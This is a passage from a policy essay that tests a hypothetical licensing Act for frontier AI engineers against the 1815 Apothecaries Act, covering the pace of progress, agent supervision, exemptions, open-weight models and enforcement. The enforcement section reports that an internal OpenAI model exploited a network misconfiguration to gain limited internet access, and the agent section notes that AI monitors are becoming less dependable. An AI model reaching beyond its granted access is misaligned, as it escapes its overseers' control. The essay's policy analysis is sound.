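METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark scores and found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

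If Anthropic kept up twice the old pace for five years, an apprentice would see ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. At 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, the ends of METR's rough range, the apprentice would see six and a half or fifteen years' worth. The pace could easily change in that time. METR was concerned that AI-assisted research could compound, and Chan and Huamani report that METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding Anthropic back.

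These figures come from tasks that a computer can grade, and METR warned that they might not apply to less defined work, which is mostly what an apprenticeship is meant to teach. A beginner can learn from a good supervisor when to distrust an encouraging result and when to stop a training run, and this judgement probably goes out of date slowly. That is a decent argument for some months of supervised practice, but, like the Society's defence of bedside experience in 1833, it does not justify five years.

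Clause 3's five-year apprenticeship would also work against the main purpose of a modern licence, which is to let an engineer refuse a dangerous instruction. Only a dozen or so companies could offer one. A trainee who refused to skip a safety test would be defying the people who decided whether she qualified, so for those five years she would have less freedom to object than an ordinary employee has now.

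The obvious change is to replace the fixed term with perhaps a year of supervised work, let the examiners change its length, and require engineers to renew their certificates often. A trainee who fell out with her employer should be able to finish elsewhere without starting again. But the five-yearly check on British doctors seems to have driven some competent ones out of the health service, and an annual check on AI engineers would take up the time of the people who run the safety tests.

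### Clause 4: assistants who are not people

The 1815 Act required an apothecary's assistant to hold his own cheap certificate. At a frontier developer, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now do much of the assisting, and AI writes most of the code. Clause 4 would not cover these agents because it applies to "any person".

An extreme case is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. If there were 36 agents and they ran day and night, they would have done about 9,500 hours of work. A researcher who supervised them for 12 hours a day would have had 132 hours, or 50 seconds for each hour of an agent's work, which is too little time to read it all.

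This hardly matters for a proof, because a program checks every step and the researcher mainly has to make sure the agents have proved the right theorem. But if an agent changes the code that trains a model, no program can confirm that the model will still be safe. The engineer has to rely on tests and on other AI models as monitors, and AISI's findings suggest those monitors are becoming less dependable.

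People still make the most important decisions. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make major contributions to the central parts of model training entirely by itself, although Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". EconoTimes reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for about two-fifths of Anthropic's current rate of progress. A law that licensed only people would leave AI's part of the work unexamined.

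Congress could make a licensed engineer responsible for everything her agents do and forbid her to use unapproved agents. In practice, this would add model approval to the occupational licence. Lorica thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate an internal model before they use it to develop the next one, but he asks who would set the criteria. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

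The engineer's responsibility would be partly fictional, since she would be answering for work she had no time to read. The law could limit her to as many agents as she could properly supervise. This would make her responsibility real, but her team would have to give up much of the speed that makes agents valuable, and competitors in other countries would not.

### Clause 5: people already in practice

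Clause 5 would exempt everyone already training frontier models on 1 August 2027, the same people whose work made Congress worry. The 1815 Act had the same flaw, since it exempted apothecaries who were already practising.

The exemption for existing engineers would take a long time to lose its effect. If a company replaced a tenth of its engineers each year and stayed the same size, 59 per cent of them would still be exempt after five years. The proportion would fall faster at a company that was growing quickly. But if agents take over junior engineers' work, companies may hire fewer newcomers, who are the only people who would need a licence. The senior staff who decide how to train a model would probably be among the last to need a licence.

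The imaginary Act also would not cover models that already exist. A company could keep using and selling a model even if everyone who made it would have failed the examination. If that model helped to build its successor, as models now do, the exemption would in effect extend to the successor.

*Medical and Philosophical Intelligence* suggested, as a compromise, that the apprentices of 1815 who had already begun shorter terms make up the missing time as assistants and then sit the examination. A drafter could treat today's engineers similarly by giving everyone already in practice a temporary certificate and, say, 18 months to pass.

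Removing the exemption would make licensing awkward to start. The first examiners would have no certificates themselves, so somebody would have to choose them by reputation from the same small group that needed examining. A company whose best security engineer failed might lose her just when it needed her. The bill would also be harder to pass, because frontier engineers would have much less reason to support a law that could end their careers.

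### Clause 6: open-weight models and foreign developers

The druggists' exemption left the apothecaries' main competitors free to prescribe over the counter. Open-weight and foreign developers would be in a similar position under clause 6. The two groups overlap, since the best open-weight models come from China.

An exemption for open-weight models would be worse than a gap in coverage, because an American company could escape the Act by publishing its model, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, or trained parameters.

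How much this matters depends on how far behind the open-weight models are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and at the end of 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. Comparisons of public models understate the gap because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag stays the same, since three months covers twice as much progress if the leaders are improving twice as fast as before.

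Suppose the gap is six months and a licence delays each new American model by two. Network defenders would still have the American model four months before an open-weight equivalent appeared. If the licence delayed it by eight months, the unlicensed model would arrive first and the delay would have achieved little. This assumes that slowing the leaders doesn't slow the followers. It probably would, because the followers learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers, but nobody knows by how much.

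American law can affect foreigners' access to a model that an American company runs on its own computers. The export controls of June 2026 barred Anthropic only from giving foreigners access to Mythos and Fable without a licence. Khawam explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world. This ended foreign access at once, but officials could not do the same with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

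Druggists and foreign models differ in whom they can harm. A druggist's mistake harmed his own customer, while a foreign model could be used to attack Americans who have never heard of its developer. But open-weight models also have a benefit that druggists did not offer. Any researcher can examine one without the company's permission, so a ban would make some safety research harder.

Congress could extend the Act to everyone who builds a frontier model offered in the United States, wherever they work. The European Union already applies its AI Act to foreign developers who sell there. Congress could also control the supply of advanced chips, which developers need to train a model before they can publish it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right points.

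A foreign developer could avoid licensing by leaving the American market, and Americans could still download its model. Restrictions on publishing models would end up in court, and Thorlin (2026) thinks earlier rulings have left the federal government little room to impose them (*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*). Requiring an engineer in Hangzhou to hold a certificate would take an agreement with China, which would presumably want a say in the content of the exam.

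### Clause 7: catching the unlicensed

The clearest advantage of a licence for AI engineers over the licence of 1815 is that it would be easier to enforce. The Society had to look for thousands of unqualified practitioners in villages across England and Wales, while a regulator of frontier AI would have to watch perhaps a dozen well-known companies.

Frontier AI teams also need enormous buildings. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 32,000 of these chips for three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would use roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, but the largest training runs use well over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A site of this size can be found through power companies,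 chip suppliers and satellite images.

A data centre is much easier to find than an offence committed inside it. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the two uses look much alike from outside. It is even harder to tell whether someone has skipped a safety test or given an agent too much access. Lorica describes how one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a mistake in the network settings in September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. The company was not hiding from the authorities, and satellite images would not have shown the problem.

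A detection rate that would be excellent in most occupations might not be enough for frontier AI, either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of twelve developers has a one in ten chance of a serious breach in any year, and that the regulator catches 95 per cent of breaches in time. It would miss one about every seventeen years, or less often if breaches were rarer. The Society missed far more than that every week, but each unlicensed apothecary could harm only his own patients. A single missed breach at a frontier developer could conceivably kill more people than all the unlicensed apothecaries did.

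The penalties in clause 7 would deter few frontier engineers, because most earn more than $2,500 in a week. The bar on suing for payment would not affect a company that charges its customers in advance.

Sharing the fine with the informer is an idea worth keeping. In 1815 it rewarded jealous competitors, but at a frontier AI developer the person most likely to know about a skipped test is another employee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. An AI law could combine such rewards with fines based on a company's revenue, a duty on data centres to report large training runs, and on-site inspectors who can stop a run before it does harm.

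This would be far more intrusive than anything the Society's searchers did in apothecaries' shops. Inspectors would have access to some of the world's most valuable secrets, and foreign spies would try to recruit them. Engineers who knew that a colleague might earn millions by reporting them would act more carefully, but they would probably also be more careful about what they wrote down.
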